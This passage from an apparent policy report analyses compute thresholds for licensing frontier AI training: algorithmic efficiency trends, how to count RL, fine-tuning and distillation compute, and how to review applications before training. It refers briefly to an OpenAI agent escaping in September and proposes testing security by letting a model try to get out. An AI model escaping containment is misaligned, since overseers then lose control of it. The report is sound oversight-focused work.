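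Nobody knows *d* precisely. After reviewing the estimates in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold each year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. A tenfold annual fall means *d* = 12 ÷ log₂(10), or about 3.6 months. By contrast, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses a halving time of 8.4 months for pre-training. That value comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

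The table shows what each value would do to a limit of 10^26.

| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by | Halving time *d* | Growth in effective limit over three years | Where the limit must be after three years to keep its original strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2× | 12 months | 8× | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months | 20× | 5 × 10^24 |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× | 10^23 |
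| Ho, high end | 50× | 2.1 months | 125,000× | 8 × 10^20 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates even faster progress, with the compute needed to reach a given capability halving about every two months. If that is right, a three-year-old threshold is useless.

Much of this spread comes from having too little data. The usual method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line to measure how fast the compute fell. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a line may be based on only a handful of models, and Ho found that some lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Another common method assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is false and could bias the estimate in either direction.

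A license may also lose its effect more slowly than Ho's best guess implies. The estimates mostly measure how little compute developers need to match a capability that somebody already has. One way to save compute is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. But someone has to train the large model first. If a regulator refuses that run, nobody can distill from it, and the first developer to reach a new and dangerous capability has to use more compute to get there.

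The other reason is that part of the measured progress may depend on ever-larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs. As Epoch AI recounts, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A law that limited the size of runs would therefore prevent some of those gains.

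On this account, efficiency at 10^23 FLOP has improved about 2.2-fold a year, which would multiply the effective limit by 11 over three years, not 1,000. However, the paper's experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 2.2 figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

A cautious designer should probably plan for the tenfold rate, at which a threshold would be ten times too high after one year. Few legislatures amend a technical law every year, so an agency needs the power to lower the threshold itself. MIRI's proposed treaty would let its technical staff do so immediately for thirty days, after which the governments would have to agree.

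The EU already has a power of this sort, but officials need time to use it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given its criteria for designating systemic-risk models a lower priority for the year.

Lowering the threshold also has a limit. *The Closing Window*, by MIRI's Peter Barnett, points out that if algorithms kept improving, a single consumer graphics card might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, making compute rules useless. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

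### How many runs each number would catch

Each time a regulator lowers the threshold, more developers need a license. Even if the threshold stays fixed, the number of runs above it grows quickly, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year and other developers increase their compute too.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
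| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Count by Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 | not given | about 30 (10 to 80) | Projection by Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | Median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) |
| Start of 2030 | not given | over 200 (about 60 to 530) | Projection by Epoch AI |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 were Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI listed 22 more models that it could not confidently place below 10^25. For many closed models, it had to infer compute from benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they could easily misclassify a model near the threshold. A licensing agency would not have that problem because it would see the developer's own plans.

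These counts probably understate an agency's workload, because they include only publicly known models and treat several versions built on one base model as a single model. An agency would also have to review runs that failed or were never announced. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later, which would mean roughly one application every two and a half weeks. Belfield's expectation that a few companies would each do one or two frontier runs a year is still plausible, but only if the amount of compute that counts as "frontier" keeps rising.

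Licensing would take far more work at MIRI's threshold. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 by 2025, and the treaty requires approval starting at 10^22, with American and Chinese inspectors physically present at each facility. That is realistic only as part of a near-halt in AI development, which is the treaty's purpose.

A threshold defined relative to the largest run so far could keep the caseload steady, at a level an agency could staff for. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a rule covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028.

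But this rule raises the threshold over time, when someone worried about takeover would want it to fall. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, so does the threshold, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If that compute falls tenfold each year, then after two years an unlicensed developer just below the threshold could build a model that would originally have needed 25 × 100, or 2,500, times the original threshold.

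### Working out a number

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares compute thresholds above, at, and below the frontier. Models that reach a threshold above the frontier would have new capabilities that are hard to predict. Models at the frontier may already have dangerous capabilities. A threshold below the frontier is the most cautious choice but may burden developers needlessly. In March 2025 the paper placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP and treated 10^26 as beyond it, but Grok-3, released a month earlier, had already used several times 10^26. Setting a threshold relative to the frontier therefore requires better information than outsiders usually have.

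A designer could instead start from the size of the largest training runs whose models people have tested hard and used widely without disaster. The designer would then decide how often the agency will revise the threshold, and divide the starting figure by the efficiency gain expected between revisions.

Suppose the regulator is comfortable with models trained with 10^26 FLOP using today's methods, and revises the threshold every two years. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls eightfold in two years, so the threshold should be about 1.3 × 10^25, close to the EU's. If it falls tenfold a year, it falls a hundredfold in two years, and the threshold should be 10^24, which is where MIRI puts its ban. At that rate, a regulator that revised the threshold every year could set it at 10^25 and get the same protection, so frequent revision greatly benefits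 developers as well as the public.

The agency must also be able to review properly all the applications a threshold would require, and to catch developers who don't apply. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility with 1,000 H100 chips is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building in satellite images. Running at half its peak 16-bit speed, such a facility would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Unless the government can track chips by other means, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would mainly constrain developers who are willing to obey it.

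### Whether compute should decide anything

The best-known critic of these thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI when *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* appeared in 2024. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models regularly overtake larger, older ones because developers clean their data better, distill from other models or spend more computation on each answer. Scaling laws predict a model's average error, not whether it can do a particular dangerous thing. Hooker also argues that governments had little evidence that risk changed at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. If governments were going to use compute at all, she wanted a threshold that changed as new models were released, combined with other measures of risk.

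Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is to serve as a first filter. Under both the EU law and the American order, a developer that crossed the threshold mostly had to report and run tests, and the results could then inform what else it had to do. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but say that these, like the number of users, come too late for a first filter. They also argue that a compute limit is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally gets a weaker model.

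Hooker is right about the facts, and later estimates have strengthened the critique. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and capability to shift gradually, but it has changed tenfold each year. They are right, though, that no other measure is available before training. Hooker's alternatives either need a finished model or, in the case of a threshold that follows the market, leave increasingly capable models unreviewed. A license before training therefore has to use compute or something very similar.

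A license does more than filter runs, though. It also decides whether a run may go ahead, and in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung warn against using compute to make that kind of decision. Defenders of licensing can answer that compute only determines who must apply. They can also point out that Heim and Koessler allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Holding a run until someone has reviewed it fits that description.

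If compute determines only which training runs are reviewed, the review must be able to tell applicants apart on safety. Otherwise the agency will treat every applicant alike, and the outcome will depend on compute alone. After a few years, one could check the agency's records to see whether runs of the same size have ever received different decisions for safety reasons.

Nobody reviews runs below the threshold, so they can proceed simply because they are small. For sudden takeover, missing a dangerous small run is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless large one, which is what critics of licensing tend to worry about. It would help if the agency could also require applications for smaller runs, and the EU has a similar power over models below its threshold. For example, if a developer's previous model did unusually well on tests of AI research or hacking, the agency could require an application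 for its successor, whatever the size of the run.

MIRI's ban openly does what Koessler and co-authors warn against, because MIRI expects better evidence to arrive too late. *The Closing Window* explains why a dangerous model discovered late would be hard to contain. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and there is no known way for a developer to prove that it has deleted them all. If that is right, a government that waits for test results can't simply undo a bad run. Someone who thinks the next few runs are very unlikely to be that dangerous will still think a blanket ban gives up too many benefits.

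### Using company size or spending instead

Some people would regulate the companies that train large models instead of measuring individual training runs. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They suggest a trigger such as $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. The law would then cover everything a large developer does, including its experiments, internal use of models and security.

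A spending threshold deals with several of the problems above. Better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way, because a company at the frontier tends to spend its savings on more research. A company also can't escape it by splitting one large run into several, or by using many small experiments to prepare a run just under the limit. The regulator doesn't have to decide how to count a run's compute, but it would have to decide which spending counts as AI research, and companies might dispute those decisions.

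Revenue is a worse measure than spending. A revenue threshold would cover large retailers and banks that train nothing dangerous, and it would miss well-funded laboratories that have no customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within its first year without a product to sell.

Both measures, like compute thresholds, would miss a small group that copied a frontier capability cheaply. California's governor raised a similar objection to size-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047. This gap may matter less than it seems for sudden takeover, because the first developer to reach a new capability is likely to be rich, and large companies will have had the capability for months by the time a small group can copy it.

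A company-wide rule also can't replace a check before a particular run. It identifies which companies to supervise, but Anthropic and OpenAI would always be covered, so the agency couldn't use it to decide when to step in. The two triggers work better together, and how a statute combines them matters. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Requiring both makes sense for a transparency law because it spares start-ups.

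A licensing rule meant to prevent takeover should require any developer to get approval for a training run above, say, 10^26 operations. For companies that spend billions on AI research, the threshold should be 10^25, since they are the most likely to have algorithms that make a smaller run dangerous.

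## Counting a run's compute, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Two developers who trained the same model could report compute totals that differ by a factor of two or more, depending on which stages they counted and what chip utilization they assumed. A company near the licensing threshold has reason to prefer the lower total, so a licensing law needs counting rules as well as that threshold. The European Union has published detailed counting rules for a notification requirement, and most of them would also work for licensing.

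### The hardware method

The rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the number of seconds they run, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips reach on average. If the chip count changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

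The other method starts from the model's design. For a large transformer, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is about two operations per weight to make each prediction, plus four to work out how to correct the weights. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula works well for pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model also generates text, sometimes a great deal, which the formula doesn't cover.

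Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and must document their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts both approaches in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*.

Two smaller conventions can each change the compute count by a factor of two. The Commission and the Forum count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Since many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, a developer who trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit speed for *H* counts only half the operations. Chips also combine a multiplication and an addition in one step, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts as two operations because chip makers usually do. A statute should specify how to handle both.

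According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The 2025 text of the guidelines appears to be current, because the Commission's page still presented them in August 2026 as guidance for the August 2025 deadline. However, *EU AI Act News* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two different 2026 dates for them, which might suggest a revision.

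### Thomson 1, stage by stage

In 2026 the information company Thomson Reuters used the hardware method to report the compute behind its Thomson 1 models. The company started with Qwen3.5-397B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further for legal, tax and news work (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). It used NVIDIA B200 chips, which have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

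The work began with continued pre-training, in which the model learns to predict new text. It took 128 chips just under 12 days, at an estimated 85% utilization:

128 × 1,021,968 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.85 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP

The table applies the same formula to each later stage of the larger Thomson model.

| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilization | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
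| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5 × 10^21 |
| RL, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Scoring answers, stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 | 35% | 6 × 10^21 |
| RL, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Scoring answers, stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 | 56% | 2 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

RL and scoring make up 44% of the total. Other language models did the scoring on separate chips, which account for about 6%. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train a scoring model, but it doesn't exempt the compute used to run one during RL, so Chen and colleagues were right to include that compute.

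The utilization figures are the weakest part of the calculation. Chen and colleagues measured them on a smaller model and applied them to the larger one. The figure for the first RL stage is 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. If the figures for both RL stages were off by their full spread in the same direction, the total would change by about 16%, which is within the Commission's margin.

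Assuming a flat 30% utilization throughout changes the total much more, cutting it by more than half to 2.1 × 10^23. Chen and colleagues call that assumption conservative, but for a license it is lenient because it lowers the count. In a comparison of research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for pre-training and only 5–20% for RL, because generating text uses chips less fully. Thomson's 85% is so far above these ranges that it may measure something else, such as the share of time the chips were busy, which can be high even when they do a small fraction of their peak arithmetic.

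A regulator can avoid much of this argument by setting *U* to 1, which gives a ceiling on the operations the chips could have done in the time they ran. For Thomson's chips, that ceiling is 7.1 × 10^23, about one-fourteenth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Only a developer whose ceiling is above the threshold would have to show, with records, that its chips ran slowly enough to stay under it.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

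A few years ago, a regulator could have left RL out of compute counts without changing the totals for many training runs. For most language models, post-training used about 1% as much compute as pre-training until around September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found RL methods that taught models to reason at length, and extra post-training became worthwhile.

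Epoch AI roughly estimates that newer post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. Instead of spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, a company could spend $20 million and $2 million. The total would fall about ninefold, so a licensing threshold that covered the older model could miss an equally capable new one. Epoch AI thinks this happened with OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it at coding and search. A license required only for runs at least as large as GPT-4.5's would probably not have covered GPT-5.

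Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because most of the compute budget would already be going to RL.

Reports since then are patchy but consistent with a steep rise. In mid-2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis still judged spending on RL to be generally small compared with pre-training. By January 2026, the firm's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reported that major gains were coming from more RL compute and that the labs were concentrating on scaling it. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied, post-training Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, took more compute than pre-training its base model.

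RL's share of compute also varies widely between projects. Thomson's RL stages took 57% of its chip-hours but 44% of its FLOP, because the chips ran less efficiently during RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for the RL run behind its released model, or 1.4% of a total of roughly 53,000. That list leaves out discarded runs, retries and experiments.

None of these figures gives RL's share of compute at a frontier company in 2026, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that data on RL scaling are thin. It seems safe to say that RL grew from about 1% of a run's compute in 2024 to a large part of some runs by 2026. A licensing agency could ask each applicant for the figure instead of estimating it.

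One objection to counting RL and pre-training operations equally is that an RL operation may teach a model less. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains why that might be. If a model writes a million tokens while attempting a long task and then learns only whether it passed, it gets at most one bit of information. In pre-training, it learns something from nearly every token, so the difference in information per FLOP could be around a millionfold.

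But information is a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI estimates that $2 million of RL replaced $180 million of pre-training, which would mean that early RL operations contributed far more than average. Both estimates can be right, because the early gains took little compute and long tasks take a lot. Any fixed weighting would have been badly wrong either early on or later, so counting every operation once is the better rule.

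### What else belongs in the total

The AI Act counts compute from activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission applies this as a general rule that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The rule covers a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, even though they aren't on the Act's list. Failed attempts count too, because the model learns by comparing them with successful ones. For models that pose no systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights.

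*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also recommends starting with all compute that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's weights, and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. A developer who wants to leave something out must then justify it, which is sensible when training methods change faster than regulations.

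California's SB 53 has a simpler rule, which counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Aguirre's plan has the widest count, going back through every computation that could have affected the model's output, including those of other AI systems, and stopping only where a person has significantly changed the material.

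| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, RL | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Generating training data that is public | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a larger model used for distillation | Excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Excluded | Not mentioned | Probably excluded |
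| Safety tests and other diagnostics | Excluded | Not mentioned | Excluded if they don't affect the model |

The exclusion for safety tests is easy to defend, because a developer shouldn't have to choose between testing a model and staying below a threshold. The exclusion for public data is more of a concession, which the Commission makes because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text.

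Distillation is harder to count. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, 10^24 to generate private training data with it, and 2 × 10^24 to train a small model on that data. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU guidelines but 5.3 × 10^25 under Aguirre's rule, nearly 18 times as much.

Aguirre's rule would make little difference to a frontier company whose runs grow fivefold with each generation. Even if every model inherited all the compute of its predecessors, its total would rise by at most 25% (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). The rule would mainly affect small models that learn from big ones. This would close a gap, but a start-up that distills a customer-service chatbot would need the same license as the company that built the original.

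The EU's exclusion of the teacher model's compute seems reasonable when the teacher already went through review, because a distilled model usually can't surpass its teacher. It is much less reasonable when nobody reviewed the teacher, for instance because a company in another country trained it. A licensing law could therefore exclude the teacher's compute only if the teacher had a license or fell below the threshold.

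Failed runs matter because the final run is often a minority of what a company spends, as Epoch AI found at all three companies it examined. If a license counted every experiment, it would be hard to tell which model each one belonged to. Yet *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out discarded branches creates loopholes. When a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts all 100, because the developer needed them all to find those 10. By the same reasoning, a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the best should count every version.

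The Commission's exclusions also reflect the purpose of the AI Act, which regulates models that reach the market, whereas a training license regulates runs. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is later abandoned still produces a model during training, and in a fast takeover that model could be as dangerous as one meant for sale. A licensing law should therefore apply its threshold to every run, whatever happens to the resulting model.

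### Models that start from other models

Thomson's total of 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP leaves out the compute used to train Qwen3.5-397B before Thomson Reuters downloaded it. When the Commission assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, it asks developers to include the compute behind any weights they start from. Chen and colleagues describe Thomson as well below 10^25 FLOP, but the combined total would exceed that if Qwen3.5-397B took more than about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

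The Commission applies a separate test to companies that modify somebody else's model. A company takes on a provider's legal duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't.

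If Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate the compute used to train the Qwen model, its own compute would be 14 times the limit for modifying an ordinary model but one-seventh of the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model. The company could therefore use more compute without exceeding the limit if it had started from a more dangerous model.

This makes sense if the aim is to spare small firms paperwork, as the Commission says it is, but it would be a poor rule for a license. Someone who started from a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could add almost 10^25 more without becoming its provider. A third is also a lot of compute for post-training. In Epoch AI's example, RL that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training improved the model as much as making the pre-training ten times larger.

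Scher and colleagues set a fixed limit of 10^23 on further training of existing models instead of using a ratio, so an inspector doesn't need to know how much compute the original developer used. Thomson would exceed that limit by a factor of 4.6. Its final training run cost less than $450,000 in chip time, and a technical team of no more than three dozen people developed it.

Thomson also shows what such a strict limit would give up. Chen and colleagues raised the model's average score across their benchmarks from 73.0 to 78.5, with large gains on legal work. Its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and coding is one of the skills that people worried about takeover watch most closely. The results are therefore weak evidence of danger, but they are fairly good evidence that further training with little compute can be useful.

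American law has treated fine-tuning inconsistently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. SB 53 counts later modifications together with the original run, but it appears to cover only developers who themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. If so, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify another developer's model, itself trained with 9 × 10^25, would fall outside the law even though the total exceeds 10^26.

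Developers can also make a new model by merging the weights of several models, reusing parts of one, or enlarging a small trained model and training it further. Counting only the latest stage would miss the compute used to produce the earlier weights. The Commission includes the compute used to produce all the weights that go in, which works if the regulator knows where they came from. An application should therefore list every model that supplies weights or private training data, with an estimate of its compute.

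A model's total compute, including what it inherits from earlier training, indicates how capable it might become, while the compute added by a new run indicates how much that run might change it. A sensible rule would require a license when the total exceeds the threshold and the new run uses more than some small fixed amount. If the rule were based only on the total, every minor update to a frontier model would need its own license.

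### Why the license has to cover the plan

Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training followed by 4 × 10^24 of RL, in a country that requires a license above 10^25. Pre-training alone is below the threshold, so the developer needs a license only if RL counts too, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25.

The developer starts pre-training on 1 March and finishes at the end of May. RL uses half as many operations but could easily take just as long, because the chips run less efficiently. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's efficiency ranges, 25% for pre-training and 12.5% for RL, the two stages need the same chip time. RL would then run from June to the end of August, and the count would pass 10^25 operations in mid-July.

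If developers needed approval only once the compute count passed the threshold, the regulator would first hear of this model four and a half months into the run. By then the pre-trained weights would have existed for six weeks, and the model would be halfway through the kind of training during which OpenAI's agent escaped in September. For the license to be a check before training, the law must apply to the total compute the developer plans to use, and the developer must request the license before the first stage.

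The EU already applies most of this logic to its notices. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it isn't, they have to keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life. Erben, Negele and colleagues propose notification at a similar point, when the company commits resources to pre-training. SB 53 also covers models that a developer "will" train with more than 10^26 operations.

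A 30% margin of error is a bigger problem for a license than for a notice. A developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, stay within the margin and end up using 1.17 × 10^25. To catch every run that will pass 10^25, the law would have to require an application from anyone planning more than about 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3). In the example above, pre-training alone would then require a license.

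Plans can also change during a run. The same developer might have planned 10^24 of RL, which would have kept the run at 9 × 10^24, and then found in June that RL was working unusually well. A regulator would most want to look at the run at that point, so the developer should have to stop and apply for a license before committing to the larger total. The regulator could no longer refuse pre-training, but it could at least test the model before deciding.

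If extensions were easy to get, some developers would give low estimates and ask for more later. A license could discourage this by setting a compute budget for each stage and treating any increase as a new application, with penalties if the developer's own records show that it expected the increase all along.

### Training that never stops

A planned total makes sense only if training ends, and some training doesn't. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using Composer and turns their reactions into rewards. It then retrains the model and ships a new version every five hours, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. That is about 1,750 versions a year, and none of them alone would look like a training run worth licensing.

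It is hard to say when such a model's training began. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built the model by continuing the pre-training of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and then applying large-scale RL. If training began with Kimi's pre-training, it began at another company in another country, before Cursor had any plans it could have reported. Counting only from Cursor's own work would leave out the compute Moonshot used.

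The Commission's guidelines give a partial answer. They start a model's life at the beginning of its large pre-training run and treat all later work on it by the same provider as part of that model. This prevents a developer from resetting the count by renaming each update. But the count then only rises, and it could pass the threshold during an update no different from the one before it.

For example, a developer might have trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then use another 10^22 FLOP for each five-hour update, which about 1,100 H100 chips could manage at half speed. The model would reach 10^25 FLOP after 200 updates, or about six weeks. If the developer had to apply for a license at that point, the process would interrupt a service that people were using, over an update that added only 0.1% to the total compute. The regulator would be under heavy pressure to approve the application.

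It would be better to license an amount of compute over a period. The developer would apply for, say, the next six months of training, stating the model's total so far and the most it might add. The regulator could test the current version and approve a compute budget, and the developer would apply again before using it up. In the example above, six months of updates would add about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer would have to apply at the start, while the model was still under the threshold.

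This is more complicated than making a single decision before a single run. The regulator would have to check that the developer stayed within its budget. If the model improved much faster than forecast in the application, the regulator would also need the power to reopen the decision early, however much compute the developer had used.

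## Judging an application before the model exists

When a planned run exceeds the threshold, the developer has to persuade somebody that it is safe to start. At that stage the model is only a design, training data and a budget. Belfield would have the developer submit a safety case based on evidence of the capabilities and risks it expects, details of its security and plans for testing. An agency could also ask how the developer would shut the run down and what staff could do with the model before release. Inspectors can check some of this when the application arrives, but the rest consists of predictions and promises.

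### What inspectors can check at once

The security plan is the part of the application that inspectors can check most thoroughly. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on five levels. A company at the third level can probably keep out criminal gangs and stop insiders, and Belfield found in 2024 that no AI company had reached it. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, RAND's Smith (2024) proposes that licenses require specific measures, such as secure facilities and hardware, limits on access to the model, and programs to catch insiders. Inspectors can visit the data center and hire people to try to break in. They should also test security from the inside by letting the developer's best existing model try to get out, as OpenAI's agent did in September.

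A shutdown plan would state who can stop the run, how fast, on what evidence, and where every copy of the weights is. The developer can rehearse it before training by running a small job on the same chips and letting the agency order a halt without warning. A drill can prove that the shutdown procedure works but not that anyone will use it, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed. The plan would be better if certain alerts stopped the run automatically and the developer needed the agency's agreement to restart.

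Limits on internal use could keep a new model from working on its successor. Companies can impose such limits when they want to. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with an unreleased model called Astra wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. It also monitored every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

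In an application, though, such a limit is a promise about what the company will do months later. Drug companies have a poor record of keeping such promises. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had committed to. An AI agency could avoid some of this by refusing to consider a company's next application until the company had kept the promises in its last one.

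### Forecasting what the model will be able to do

To forecast a capability, a developer trains a series of small models with the planned design and data, tests each one, fits a curve to the scores and extends the curve to the full run. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried this on two sets of math problems with Pythia, a family of eight open models. They used the formula

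−log(pass rate) = E + K ÷ C^α

where *C* is the pre-training compute, *E* is the part of the failure that more compute never removes, and *K* and *α* come from the fit. The pass rate is the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. The number of attempts matters for danger too, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 1% of single attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (1 − 0.99^100).

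They then predicted the score of the largest model, which used about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, from models that used less compute. The predictions became reliable once one of those models used about a hundredth of the largest model's compute, or about a thirtieth with 10,000 attempts per problem. Below these levels, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

If the same held at the frontier, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would need a trial of at least 10^24, which would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a small sum for an applicant. For a run of 10^27, the trial would take 10^25 and need its own license wherever the threshold was as low as the EU's. An agency could require such trials by refusing any run more than, say, 30 times larger than the biggest comparable model that the developer has tested. The rule would limit the size of each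 step even if the forecasts were poor.

Forecasts of what a model will be able to do may well turn out to be poor. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, larger models did worse, improved and then declined, showed no trend, fluctuated, or barely improved before improving sharply. The results also depended on the setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that gave the models a different number of answers to choose from.

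Some of the same researchers have since made more accurate predictions. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the results of open models so that it could continue a curve of any shape. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families it had not seen. So irregular curves can be predictable. But a low average error over 66 tasks can include a large error on one of them, and a reviewer worried about takeover cares about a few particular skills. The tasks in this research are also fairly easy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not tested such scaling forecasts on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

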